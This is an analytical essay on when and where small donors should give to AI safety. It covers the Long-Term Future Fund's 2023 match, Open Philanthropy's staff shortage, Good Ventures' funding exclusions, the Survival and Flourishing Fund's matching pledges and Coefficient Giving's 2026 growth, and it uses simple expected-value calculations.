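where V is the good per dollar of the fund's next grant and L is that of Open Philanthropy's other grants. If the two are equally good, the match adds nothing, and if Open Philanthropy's other grants are worthless, it triples the value of the gift. The Long-Term Future Fund gave donors this range of one to three times. It told anyone who knew of another organisation that was better by that margin to give there or save the money.

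By 13 September, donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million to the LTFF and $500,000 to the EA Infrastructure Fund. With the match, the LTFF could grant about $550,000 a month, enough to fund every grant at the $1 million level and about half of the additional grants at the $5 million level. Linch no longer considered either fund very short of money for the six months, though both could still use more.

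The LTFF had claimed its full match by 21 December, more than a month before the deadline. The EA Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million by then, and its fundraisers didn't expect to reach the limit. Together, the two funds had claimed $4.8 million. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)* (2023) lists about $5.03 million in grants for the two funds and their running costs. These grants probably include the match.

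If later donors would have used up the LTFF's match anyway, a dollar given to it in August brought in no extra money from Open Philanthropy and only made the matching money arrive sooner. A dollar to the EA Infrastructure Fund, however, brought in two that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Nobody could be sure in August which fund would reach its matching limit, but it was reasonable to guess that the LTFF was more likely to, because it already expected $700,000 of the $1.75 million it needed, while the EA Infrastructure Fund expected only $400,000.

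Giving earlier still had some value. Oliver Habryka, another LTFF manager, thought giving in August was substantially better than giving in December. Many people who had just finished a training programme for AI safety researchers were applying for money to continue their projects, and he expected larger funders to step in by the end of the year. The September figures suggest he was right about the urgency, but in November the LTFF was still describing promising applications it had turned down for lack of money.

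### Could donors have known to wait during the boom?

Donors who had saved their money in early 2022 could fund better projects in 2023. They had to save it themselves because the Long-Term Future Fund evens out its spending over months but generally not over years. If it received an unexpectedly large gift in a good year, it would look for more applicants and lower its threshold for funding.

Few people foresaw the collapse. *Will FTX default on an obligation to hand over their users' assets* (2021), a question on the public prediction site Metaculus, drew forecasts from 39 people. When it closed in March 2022, their combined forecast was a 2 percent chance of default by the end of that year. In late 2021, some people in effective altruism had privately put the risk of FTX failing at 10 percent a year or a little more.

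Even 10 percent would not have justified waiting, because the public plans all pointed to more money. The Future Fund was talking about up to $1 billion, and Open Philanthropy had said it aimed to roughly double its total grants across all causes in 2022 and triple them by 2025. Suppose a donor in early 2022 saw a 60 percent chance that funding for AI safety would double within a year, which would halve the value of a gift, and a 2 percent chance that it would halve, which would double the value. Otherwise nothing would change. Compared with 1 for giving immediately, waiting was worth

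0.6 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 2 + 0.38 × 1 = 0.72

before investment returns. With a 10 percent chance of collapse it was worth 0.80, and the chance had to reach 30 percent before waiting broke even. The 60 percent is invented, but anyone who believed the large funders' plans would have chosen something similar. On what they could know, most donors who waited were lucky.

Open Philanthropy lost almost half of its capital that year even though it had nothing invested in FTX. A fall in technology shares was much easier to imagine than a fraud, and that risk was a reason for small donors to keep some of their savings out of the same kinds of shares. If each dollar given did twice as much good after the crash, $10,000 held in cash could do as much good as $20,000 would have done during the boom. The same $10,000 invested like Open Philanthropy's capital would have shrunk to a little over $5,000, and the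 donor would have gained almost nothing by waiting.

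## The staff shortage of 2023–2024 and the gaps donors filled

By early 2024 the worst of the crash was over, but Open Philanthropy was still spending slowly on AI. The reader who found Berger's plans for that year far too conservative estimated that even after the planned doubling, grants for AI risk would total at most $300 million a year, under 2 percent of the money available. Many of the people who had thought most about when AGI would arrive expected it within ten years, and a good share of them within five.

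Open Philanthropy blamed a shortage of staff. It replied that it was putting a lot of effort into hiring but still couldn't find enough qualified people for its AI roles.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy had about 110 employees and was giving away more than $750 million a year, but only one employee, Ajeya Cotra, worked mainly on grants for technical AI safety research. Cotra began making grants in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, and spent the first few months on applicants who had lost FTX's money. After that, much of the job was renewing old grants and looking at projects that existing advisers had referred. Cotra put off any open call for technical proposals because one person could not have kept up with the applications.

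The exchange also included the objection that staff could have given away more dollars per hour of work by writing much larger cheques to groups they already trusted. Open Philanthropy presumably thought that extra money for those groups would do less good than the money it saved. A small donor who shared that view had little reason to give to the same groups, and should have looked among the projects that nobody at Open Philanthropy had time to evaluate.

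There may have been fewer good projects to fund than the staff shortage suggests. Peter Favaloro, who was building a new technical grantmaking team at Open Philanthropy, agreed that having too few grantmakers had held the work back. But when the staff tried to find out what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to start. This is consistent with the staffing explanation, since grantmakers spend much of their time persuading researchers to propose projects, and a search won't find projects that nobody has proposed. But it does mean that a small donor couldn't expect to find many excellent, neglected applications.

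Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, conceded that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical safety and was now trying to catch up. It had failed to hire a senior outsider to run the programme. It had also been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants, and was too slow to change its view as better AI models made such research more useful. The slow spending therefore came partly from a shortage of staff and partly from a judgment about V, the good done per dollar, that its chief executive came to think was out of date. A donor who had noticed the change in 2023 could have found projects worth more than Open Philanthropy believed, including some whose proposals its staff had read. Coefficient Giving later said it was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for technical work during this period.

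### Unread or merely queued

When a funder has too few grantmakers, some projects wait longer for its money and others never get it. Someone who spent two and a half years on the organisation's AI governance team saw staff turn down some proposals that were plausibly above the bar because they had no time to evaluate them properly, and leave others in the queue for too long.

The difference matters a great deal to a small donor. Suppose a project does V = 3 per dollar and a dollar saved by the large funder does L = 1. If no grantmaker will ever look at the project, the chance q that the funder would otherwise have paid is low, perhaps 0.1. A gift is then worth

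0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8

Now suppose the same project is in the queue and will certainly get its grant in six months, but the delay would reduce its value by a tenth. An early gift gets the project its money six months sooner, which prevents a loss of 0.3, and frees a dollar of the funder's money, worth 1, for a total of 1.3.

Waiting for a grant is riskier than that if applicants can't wait long enough. If there is a 30 percent chance that the researcher will take another job before the grant arrives, which would end the project, the gift's expected value is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1.3 = 1.81.

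One disadvantage of the unread project is that nobody has checked it. If each of the donor's choices is either as good as it looks or worthless, at least 45 percent of them must be good for the unread project to beat the safe one in the queue. A donor who knows the field could choose that well, but one picking from a list of proposals might not.

Paying for a queued project can be worth much more than 1.3 if it frees staff to investigate another project. This happens when a donor covers the whole budget before the staff start their investigation, and the applicant withdraws. Suppose the other project is the same size, also does 3 per dollar, and would otherwise have gone unread. Open Philanthropy then spends the same amount as before, and the gift has in effect paid for the extra project, so it is worth 3. A gift that covers half the budget saves no staff time. This is a reason for donors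 to take on small grants, which can need nearly as much investigation as large ones.

It is hard for outsiders to tell which projects Open Philanthropy rejected on merit and which it turned down for lack of time. Even the applicants may know only that they were rejected. A donor should ask whether anyone at Open Philanthropy discussed the project in detail before treating the rejection as a judgment of its quality. It also helps to know whether the people behind a project applied there at all. By one insider's estimate, only about 10 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's better applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes.

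### Was 2024 a slow year?

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, posted in late 2024, was based on a few hours' review of Open Philanthropy's public grants database. It put technical safety spending for the year at $28 million, 68 percent of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. Excluding those, grants had fallen from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of more than 80 percent in two years.

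Open Philanthropy's own figures, which came out later, are much higher.

| 2024 figure | What it covers | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| $28 million | Grants in the database's AI risk category, without policy grants | *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* |
| About $50 million | Commitments to technical AI safety research projects | Berger |
| $168 million | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and field building | Coefficient Giving |

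Most of the difference between $28 million and $168 million comes from what each figure counts. Open Philanthropy had a separate team that paid for courses, mentoring programmes and career grants. The analyst's filter missed many of those grants because they were in a different category of the database. The $50 million figure is the fairer comparison.

Timing probably explains much of the remaining $22 million difference. The full-year projection implies that the count covered about ten months, and Open Philanthropy publishes grants some time after it commits the money. Berger also warned that the database reflected the organisation's work less and less accurately, since it generally leaves out grants that other donors make on Open Philanthropy's advice. The analyst classified most grants by their names alone and expected some errors.

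The analyst's count was more complete for evaluations than for other technical work. The analyst found about $19 million for evaluations, most of the roughly $25 million Berger reported for benchmarks. If Berger's $50 million included the benchmark money, about $25 million went to everything else, and the analyst had found only $9 million of it. Spending on other technical work would then have fallen by about 60 percent since 2022, not 80. This comparison is rough because the 2022 figure includes some field building that Berger's total may not.

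2024 was a slow year for technical research, as the analyst thought and Berger later agreed, but not nearly as slow as it looked. Donors who relied on the count had the right reason to give early, but they could have wrongly assumed that a particular research group had lost its large funder. The group might already have had an unpublished grant on the way, and only the group could have told them.

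### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Hiring more grantmakers would not have helped projects that Good Ventures didn't want to support. In June 2024 it announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" and would by default stop adding new causes in the near term. These sub-causes made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one programme. Good Ventures made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff and explained that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin. It hoped other donors would take over some of the work.

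It did not publish a list of the excluded areas, but readers discussing *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures* worked out that they included wild animals, farmed invertebrates, gene editing and digital minds (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and helps manage the Long-Term Future Fund, said that Lightcone was excluded too. Lightcone runs LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, and is close to the "rationality" community that grew up around the forum.

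Moskovitz answered many of the complaints. He said that energy, attention and political influence were more limited than money, and that he felt responsible for what grantees did but couldn't get to know them all. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value). Habryka objected that this amounted to a blacklist of methods and associations that shut out groups working on the problem Good Ventures cared most about. Moskovitz accepted that he had used broad strokes but thought he had needed to.

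Whoever was right, small donors can learn from the argument that Good Ventures was turning down some projects because of drawbacks that fall mainly on a famous billionaire. Few people will hold a schoolteacher who gives $5,000 responsible for everything a forum's users write. If a project is good apart from those drawbacks, V can be well above Good Ventures' bar while the chance that Good Ventures would fund it is close to zero. That stays true however fast Good Ventures spends, because it can increase its AI grants without funding these groups.

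Good Ventures later relaxed its exclusions. On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term prospects. The change suggests that the small number of right-of-center grants was not due only to a shortage of good groups, as a former grantmaker had said. But in June 2024 nobody could have counted on the reversal, and a group working on digital minds still went about 16 months without its likeliest large funder.

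Some organisations found other funding. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding*, the research group Rethink Priorities reported that another foundation, the Navigation Fund, had promised to support its work on insects through 2026. The group had raised some money for research on digital minds but had no long-term commitments for it.

### What small donors were told

Late in 2024, an evaluator from that year's SFF round, writing in a personal capacity, publicly advised other donors to look first at the groups Good Ventures had ruled out funding. Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and these groups could draw on perhaps a quarter of the total. In the SFF round, they had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as the one for other applicants.

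Small donors should also look at new organisations, individuals, requests for less than about $250,000 and anything urgent, because Open Philanthropy was large, short of staff and likely to miss them. A donor could act as an "angel", finding a promising group early and passing it on to Open Philanthropy once it had grown.

The advice about excluded areas holds up well, even though SFF was funding some of the same groups. Suppose an excluded group is worth V = 2, and there is an even chance that a gift to it will lead SFF to give it less. If SFF moves the money to another excluded group that meets the same bar, L is also 2, so the gift is worth 2 whether or not SFF gives less.

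New organisations are a harder case. Open Philanthropy had a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's training, because new groups with young founders had often brought complications. This made q low, but a small donor would face the same complications and have less time to sort them out.

Open Philanthropy missed fewer small grants than people thought. Its field-building team made many grants of under $100,000, according to Putz, who worked there, and aimed to decide most applications within three months. SFF could be slower. One group that asked it for up to $1.2 million in 2024 waited about five months for a decision and got $90,000.

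The evaluator guessed that other funders would cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, which was a reason to give at once. One reader was persuaded to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than planned in order to donate quickly. If each dollar would do half as much good once those gaps were covered, the shares would have had to double in value for a later gift to do as much good. The reader might reasonably have expected them to, so the advice was less obviously right for them than for someone with money in a savings account.

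### Gaps that donors filled

The best-documented cases come from Manifund, which gives budgets to people it calls regrantors and lets them make grants quickly on their own judgment. Its list of successes was part of an appeal for donations. The listed grants total about $740,000, or 14 percent of the $5.2 million in Manifund's regranting budgets so far, and the other 86 percent presumably did less well. Several of the regrantors also worked in AI safety and knew the field far better than most small donors do. The cases can show how a small gift leads to larger ones, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

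In August 2023 four regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, then a six-month research project on how AI models develop during training. SFF gave $455,000 that autumn. Open Philanthropy began funding it later. Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* dates two Open Philanthropy grants, totaling $1,557,000, to January 2025, about 17 months after the first money arrived.

SFF's grant came so soon afterwards that it might have paid for the project's start if Manifund hadn't. The founder, Jesse Hoogland, said that the regrant let the team begin months earlier than it otherwise would have, which also suggests that the regrant mainly sped the project up. It might still have been an excellent use of $143,000. *When you donate can matter more than where* argues that even a three-month head start is very valuable when AI is moving fast. Manifund estimates that Timaeus accounts for $32 million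 of the grant to Resolution, the organisation it later joined. If that money pays for four years of work and the regrant put the whole team three months ahead, the head start is worth $2 million of work, or 14 times the gift. But this assumes that the head start lasted through three years of growth. If the team would have had to wait for Open Philanthropy to hire grantmakers in any case, much of the head start may have been lost.

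Rob Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, received $7,200 from one regrantor in October 2023. The grant let him spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million from funders including Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy. Eleos has also tested an Anthropic model for signs that its welfare might matter.

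This money seems to have been additional, since no large funder was about to pay for those five weeks, and within a year Good Ventures had left the field. It is much harder to know whether Long would have founded Eleos without it. Five weeks is a short time, and an expert of his standing might have returned to the subject from another job.

The research group Arb wanted to publish a guide to the year's work in AI safety. It had raised about $10,000 from small donors when Putz came across the project in a post by Manifund's co-founder, and Open Philanthropy then planned to add $5,000.

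The project had been eligible for Open Philanthropy's money all along. Manifund's co-founder had assumed that such a small project should seek funding elsewhere, that the application would take too long and that the answer would come too late. Arb may have thought the same. So the gifts added money only because nobody had applied to Open Philanthropy. A donor could have told Arb about the programme at no cost, and Open Philanthropy might then have paid the full $15,000.

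Lightcone Infrastructure needed much more money than the others, and its funding gap had been visible for longer. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)* recommended $2.59 million over two years for LessWrong and some exploratory projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. Anyone who read that page could see a gap coming a year before Good Ventures announced its exits.

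In late 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* asked the public for about $3 million to cover the next twelve months. Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank, enough for three and a half weeks at that rate. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone's explanation that Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for a group that did almost any rationality community building, however strong the rest of the group's case was.

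The appeal worked. In 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure spent $3.1 million more than it earned, and donations covered almost exactly that amount. Small donors gave only part of this. SFF's 2025 round recommended $661,000 outright and another $650,000 conditionally, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Lightcone Infrastructure*. If the total includes both sums, everyone else gave about $1.8 million.

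Of the four, this is the clearest case of money that a large funder would not have supplied. Good Ventures had ruled out funding Lightcone. SFF might have given somewhat more if the public had given less, but it would have had to more than double its recommendation to fill the gap alone. Waiting a year would also have been risky, since Lightcone might not have lasted. In its next appeal, in December 2025, Lightcone said it needed $2 million and would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million.

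Filling a funding gap does not necessarily mean the money did much good. In fundraising appeals, Lightcone describes itself as perhaps the most cost-effective organisation working on existential risk from AI, and reports that all its past institutional funders thought it highly cost-effective. A donor who thinks the rationality community does the field more harm than good should not give to it just because Good Ventures won't.

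The gap has since shrunk. SFF's 2026 recommendation alone was more than the $2 million Lightcone had said it needed for the year. A donor considering a gift to Lightcone this December has much less reason than in 2024 to assume that no large funder will pay.

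## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges, from 2025

At least $500,000 of the $1.3 million SFF recommended for Lightcone in 2025 depended on other people giving too. SFF had just introduced matching pledges, in which one of its funders promises to give a set amount for each dollar an applicant raises elsewhere before a deadline, up to a limit. Tallinn described the scheme as an experiment to help applicants find other donors, since so many applicants were now competing for SFF's money.

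The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed 29 matching pledges that year. About $9.7 million of the $34.33 million it recommended, or 28 percent, depended on matching. The largest pledge was $1.392 million of the $1.607 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which spent two decades on technical research and now warns the public about the race to build superintelligent AI.

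### From application to payment

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* illustrates its rules with an invented applicant, the Beta Institute. The institute asks for the first $35,000 of any recommendation as an ordinary grant. Beyond that, it proposes that SFF's funder add $2 for every $1 it raises, though applicants can choose any rate from $0.25 to $4. It aims to raise $50,000, so the largest pledge it can get is 2 × $50,000 = $100,000. It also chooses its deadline from four quarter-ends, which run from 31 December to 30 September of the following year.

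The amount the evaluators recommend determines what the institute gets. The recommended money goes first to the baseline, which is an ordinary grant, and then to the matching pledge. Any remainder is also an ordinary grant.

| Total recommended | Ordinary grant | Matching pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 |
| $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |

In the middle case, $32,500 of outside gifts would bring in the whole $65,000. After each quarter, the institute sends SFF its donors' receipts, SFF checks them, and the funder pays. The pledge isn't legally binding, and the funder makes the final decision.

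Applicants who accept matching also get a boost in the evaluation. SFF's software calculates what each group would receive without matching and uses the evaluators' curves to estimate how much good that money would do. It then repeats the estimate with the outside donations that would help claim the pledge, allowing for the share the group will probably fail to claim. If the estimate rises from 100 units to 140, the software multiplies the group's curves by 1.4 before calculating the final grants. Lower matching rates give a bigger boost, because claiming a $100,000 pledge takes $400,000 of donations at a rate of 0.25 but only $25,000 at a rate of 4.

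Tallinn stressed that applicants were free to ignore all this, but those who do are at a disadvantage because they compete for the same money as the groups that get the boost. The boost is also probably too large. It seems to count all the outside money used to claim the pledge as a result of the pledge, though some donors would have given anyway and others will have moved their gift from another good project.

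### Which gifts count

SFF matches only money that reaches the group between the announcement and the matching deadline. In 2026, a gift that arrived in June, between the application deadline and the planned announcement, didn't qualify, though the same gift would have qualified if it had been promised in June and paid in October. SFF doesn't match payments made after the matching deadline, even if they were promised in time, so a donor who spreads a gift over several years gets a match only on the part paid before then.

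A group can claim for a quarter only if at least $10,000 of matching money is due. Modeling Cooperation, which builds tools for studying competition between AI developers, had a pledge of $26,000 at a rate of 1 and warned donors that it had to raise $10,000 to receive any of it. On a strict reading of the rule, a group with this pledge that raised $8,000 in each of three quarters would get no match, while one that raised the same $24,000 in a single quarter would get $24,000, so donors to very small groups have reason to ask when others are giving.

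The donor also has to provide contact details. AI Safety Camp, a programme that helps people start research projects, asked donors who gave through Manifund to email a receipt and agree to let SFF contact them.

### What a matched dollar adds

As with Open Philanthropy's match in 2023, the value of a pledge depends on what the matching money would otherwise have done. It also depends on whether another donor would have claimed that money anyway. A matched gift is worth

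E = V + p × m × (V − L)

where p is the chance that part of the pledge would go unclaimed without the gift, m is the rate, and L is the good per dollar of whatever Tallinn does with money he keeps. If V = 2, L = 1.5, m = 1 and p = 0.3, the gift is worth 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.15. A donor who assumed that a one-to-one match doubles a gift would have expected 4.

The extra 0.15 is 7.5 percent of the gift's value without the match. A donor with these numbers would gain at most that much by holding a June gift until October, and less if the group might not get a pledge. That gain is too small to justify making a group that is short of money wait.

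SFF's rules don't specify what happens to unclaimed money. Tallinn presumably keeps it and can give it away later, probably still mostly to AI safety. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million of the 2025 round went to AI. If he puts the money into the next round, L is the value of the last projects on that round's list. The 2026 round was much larger, so L was probably lower than a donor would have guessed in 2025, which makes the match worth a little more.

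The chance p varies much more from group to group. SFF matches gifts from people who have never heard of the pledge and from large foundations that aren't funders of the round, so a group can claim its whole pledge even if the offer persuaded no one. In 2025, groups needed about $15.4 million from outside donors to claim all $8.83 million on SFF's list of pledges. Four groups that had chosen a rate of 0.25 had to raise $9.1 million of that.

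One of the four was the research group FAR.AI, which had to raise $2.9 million by the end of September 2026 to claim $719,000. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among the group's main supporters. If about a tenth of the $30 million arrived in time from funders other than Tallinn, FAR.AI claimed the full pledge. A small donor to FAR.AI could ignore the match because p was close to zero.

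A high matching rate doesn't guarantee a valuable match either. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of 3 for its $270,000 pledge. If p were still 0.3, a gift would be worth 2.45, but p was probably lower because the group needed to raise only $90,000 to claim the full pledge.

### How the 2025 pledges ended

MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million by 31 December, with the first $1.6 million matched one-to-one (MIRI, 2025). The match is larger than the $1.392 million pledged to MIRI on SFF's list. The difference is about the size of MIRI's early speculation grant, so that grant was probably part of the $0.88 million in such grants that SFF had made conditional on matching.

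By the end of Christmas Eve, donors had given $515,000, less than a third of what MIRI needed to claim the full match. They gave another $1.29 million in the last week of the year, including $582,000 on the last day. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a total of $1.80 million from about 350 donors, plus the full $1.6 million match from SFF. More than half of the donors were new, but they gave 38 percent of the money.

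On Christmas Eve a donor could reasonably have put p at 0.8, which makes a gift worth 2.4 with the values above. The margin turned out to be thin. MIRI's first count in January came to just over $1.6 million, and cheques in the post, employers' contributions and other late payments later brought it to $1.80 million. But many of the late donors were responding to the shortfall. If more people had given early, the rush at the end might have been smaller, so 0.8 was probably too high.

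Donors who waited until the last week could see how much of the pledge was left and give elsewhere if there was none. Waiting works less well when many donors do it, because early totals are then a poor guide to the final total.

Then in January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal. By MIRI's count that month, the gap was about $2.8 million, so the donor seems to have chosen the amount to fill it. If the donor would have filled whatever gap remained, each December dollar that drew a matching dollar from Tallinn made the January gift two dollars smaller. MIRI then ended up with the same total, Tallinn had a dollar less, and the anonymous donor had two dollars more. Assuming each dollar that Tallinn or the anonymous donor kept would be worth 1.5, the December dollar was worth 2 × 1.5 − 1.5 = 1.5.

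No small donor could have known this in December. Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million soon afterwards, and the two gifts and the fundraiser together roughly tripled its reserves. A donor who waited until spring to give to MIRI would have found that it needed the money much less.

SFF's list showed a match for Lightcone Infrastructure of $500,000 at a rate of 0.25, with a deadline of 31 March 2026, but Lightcone told its donors to expect 12.5 percent on up to $2.6 million, or at most $325,000. At that rate, even a donor certain that part of the pledge would otherwise go unclaimed would add only 0.125 × 0.5, or about 0.06, to a gift worth 2. The threat that Lightcone would close was a far better reason to give than the match.

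The donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) had raised $1.46 million by June. If all of that arrived before the deadline, it earned about $182,000 in matching funds, a little over half of the maximum. Gifts made by other routes may have earned more.

AI Safety Camp had $50,000 of its $110,000 pledge left when it appealed for donations during the winter, so donors had already covered more than half. Palisade Research (2025), which studies the dangers of AI systems that people might lose control of, had more left to raise. It advertised a match of up to $1.133 million, and in December it had enough money to cover about seven months of running costs. By May, after the March deadline, the page for Palisade Research's *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world* showed only $52,667 in donations. Such pages leave out cheques and foundation grants,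 so Palisade may have claimed much more of the match. But a donor who had seen a similar total in March would have had good reason to set p high and ask Palisade how much of the pledge was still open.

SFF continued the scheme in 2026. Gifts that come directly or indirectly from any of a round's funders don't count toward the match, and Moskovitz is now one of those funders. FAR.AI could probably use grants from Good Ventures to claim its pledge in 2025. If SFF applies this rule to those grants, groups can't do the same in 2026 and are more likely to need small gifts to claim their pledges.

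### Does matching bring in new money?

The last-minute rush at MIRI suggests that the match mattered to its donors, but a fundraiser has no control group. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007) describes an experiment that had one. Dean Karlan and John List sent letters to about 50,000 past donors to an American political nonprofit. A third of the letters mentioned no match, and the rest offered $1, $2 or $3 for every $1 given. The offer raised the share of people who gave from 1.8 to 2.2 percent, and the average donation per letter sent from $0.81 to $0.97, an increase of 19 percent excluding the matching money. The $2 and $3 matches did no better than the $1 match.

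If MIRI's donors responded to the same degree, they would have given about $1.51 million of their $1.80 million without the match, and the offer brought in only the other $290,000. SFF's software would have attributed several times that amount to the pledge. This is only a rough guide, because people who follow AI safety funding closely may respond more strongly to a match than people who get a letter in the post.

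Part of the 19 percent may also have come from the news that a rich donor supported the cause. In *Matched Fundraising*, Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul (2011) separated the two effects using a mailing to visitors of the Bavarian State Opera. Those who gave after an ordinary letter gave €74 on average. The average was €132 when the letter mentioned that someone had already donated €60,000, but €92 when the €60,000 was instead offered as a one-to-one match. Similar shares of people gave in each group. On this evidence, a well-publicised outright grant to MIRI might have attracted more from small donors than the pledge did.

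A match can also lead people to give sooner and then give less later. Stephan Meier (2007), in *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?*, studied students at the University of Zurich, who decided each semester whether to pay into two funds for other students. More of them contributed while the university offered a match. After the offer ended, they contributed less often than students who had never been offered one, and the drop more than cancelled the earlier gain. These were small payments by students, so the result may not hold for donors who choose a cause and follow it for years. But a group with a one-year pledge shouldn't assume that its new donors will give again after the pledge ends.

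### SFF's lists of what it left unfunded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a simpler way to direct other donors' money. After its 2024 and 2025 rounds, it published lists of what it would have funded with a larger budget. For the 2025 list, it reran its calculation twice, with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. It left out small amounts unless they were at least a tenth of what the group had requested.

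The $5 million column is the better guide to Tallinn's judgment because he specified how much he wanted to defer to each evaluator up to that amount. SFF had to extrapolate for the other $10 million.

The software spreads money so that the last dollar does roughly as much good at one group as at another, so the amounts don't rank the groups. MIRI was set to receive $30,000 of the extra $5 million and METR, the evaluation group, $220,000. This means METR could use more money before the value of its next dollar fell to the shared level. For someone giving $5,000, the two were about equally good choices by the evaluators' standards. That donor could then choose between them based on an open pledge, since 2.15 is better than 2.

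The evaluators' judgments also have weaknesses. One evaluator complains in *SFF is very suboptimal* that most had never done the job before and, by default, couldn't see what professional grantmakers knew about the applicants. A donor who knows one of the groups well may have better information than the list provides.

A gift to an organization on the list may replace money it would have received in the next round from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In 2026 SFF recommended about $2.2 million for METR, including a matching pledge of $1.426 million. The total was four times as much as the year before. The main effect of giving to METR from the 2025 list may have been that METR received the money a year sooner.

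## Coefficient Giving's growth to over $1 billion in 2026

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving a month later, asked other donors to help it fund AI safety. It gave four reasons: some excellent projects didn't suit Good Ventures, many groups needed a wider range of supporters, other funders might notice good projects that its staff had missed, and AI safety had too little money for the size of the problem.

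The last reason relied on a comparison with climate change. Philanthropists gave roughly $9–15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023, which Coefficient Giving put at about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI. The comparison shows that the field was small, but the value of another dollar depends on whether good projects are short of money. The other three reasons are more useful to someone with $5,000 because they help that person guess which good projects need it.

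Most of the practical help was for larger donors. Staff were already advising more than 20 donors, and the help they offered to people giving at least $250,000 a year included telling them about matching opportunities. Open Philanthropy had occasionally matched other donors' gifts one-to-one to encourage a grantee to find more supporters. A smaller donor would probably hear of such a match only from the grantee, so it is worth asking the grantee about one.

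### From $351 million to over $1 billion

A year later, in September 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and field building that year, more than its estimate of all philanthropic giving to the field in 2024. Its commitments had doubled to $351 million in 2025, and it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

An outside list of AI safety funders puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants at $400 million. This is the sum of the public grants in two of the organisation's funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general. It therefore probably includes AI policy grants that the $351 million leaves out, and perhaps some grants that have little to do with AI. It also leaves out unpublished grants. The list's compiler counted 226 grants, although the technical safety team alone made more than 200. Because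 the two totals cover different sets of grants, both could be correct.

Grantees also spend large commitments over several years. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they try to get around their controls. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. That is about $23 million a year for Epoch, up from less than $8.5 million a year over the previous four years. If commitments fell from $1 billion in 2026 to much less in 2027, spending would not necessarily have slowed, because grantees would still be using the 2026 money.

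Small donors had little warning of the growth. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Technical safety grants had just risen from $46 million to $157 million, and some teams planned to focus on creating new organisations, which leads to less grant spending at first. Six months later, AI giving was on track to reach almost three times its 2025 total.

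The same thing happened in global health. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. In July 2026, it raised this to $1 billion and described the increase as a one-off surge (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). In November, it announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's ordinary grants in 2027 and another $2 billion for malaria over two years (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026). A donor who held money back in July because they expected funding to return to normal in 2027 would have learned in November that this was wrong.

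### Why it sped up

Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons for increasing its AI grants. Its head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking had come to expect transformative AI sooner because of quick progress in AI, AI companies' revenue growth and her own daily use of AI. Coefficient Giving also expected a lot of new philanthropic money and wanted organisations to be ready for it. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, it considered money now worth more than money in two years.

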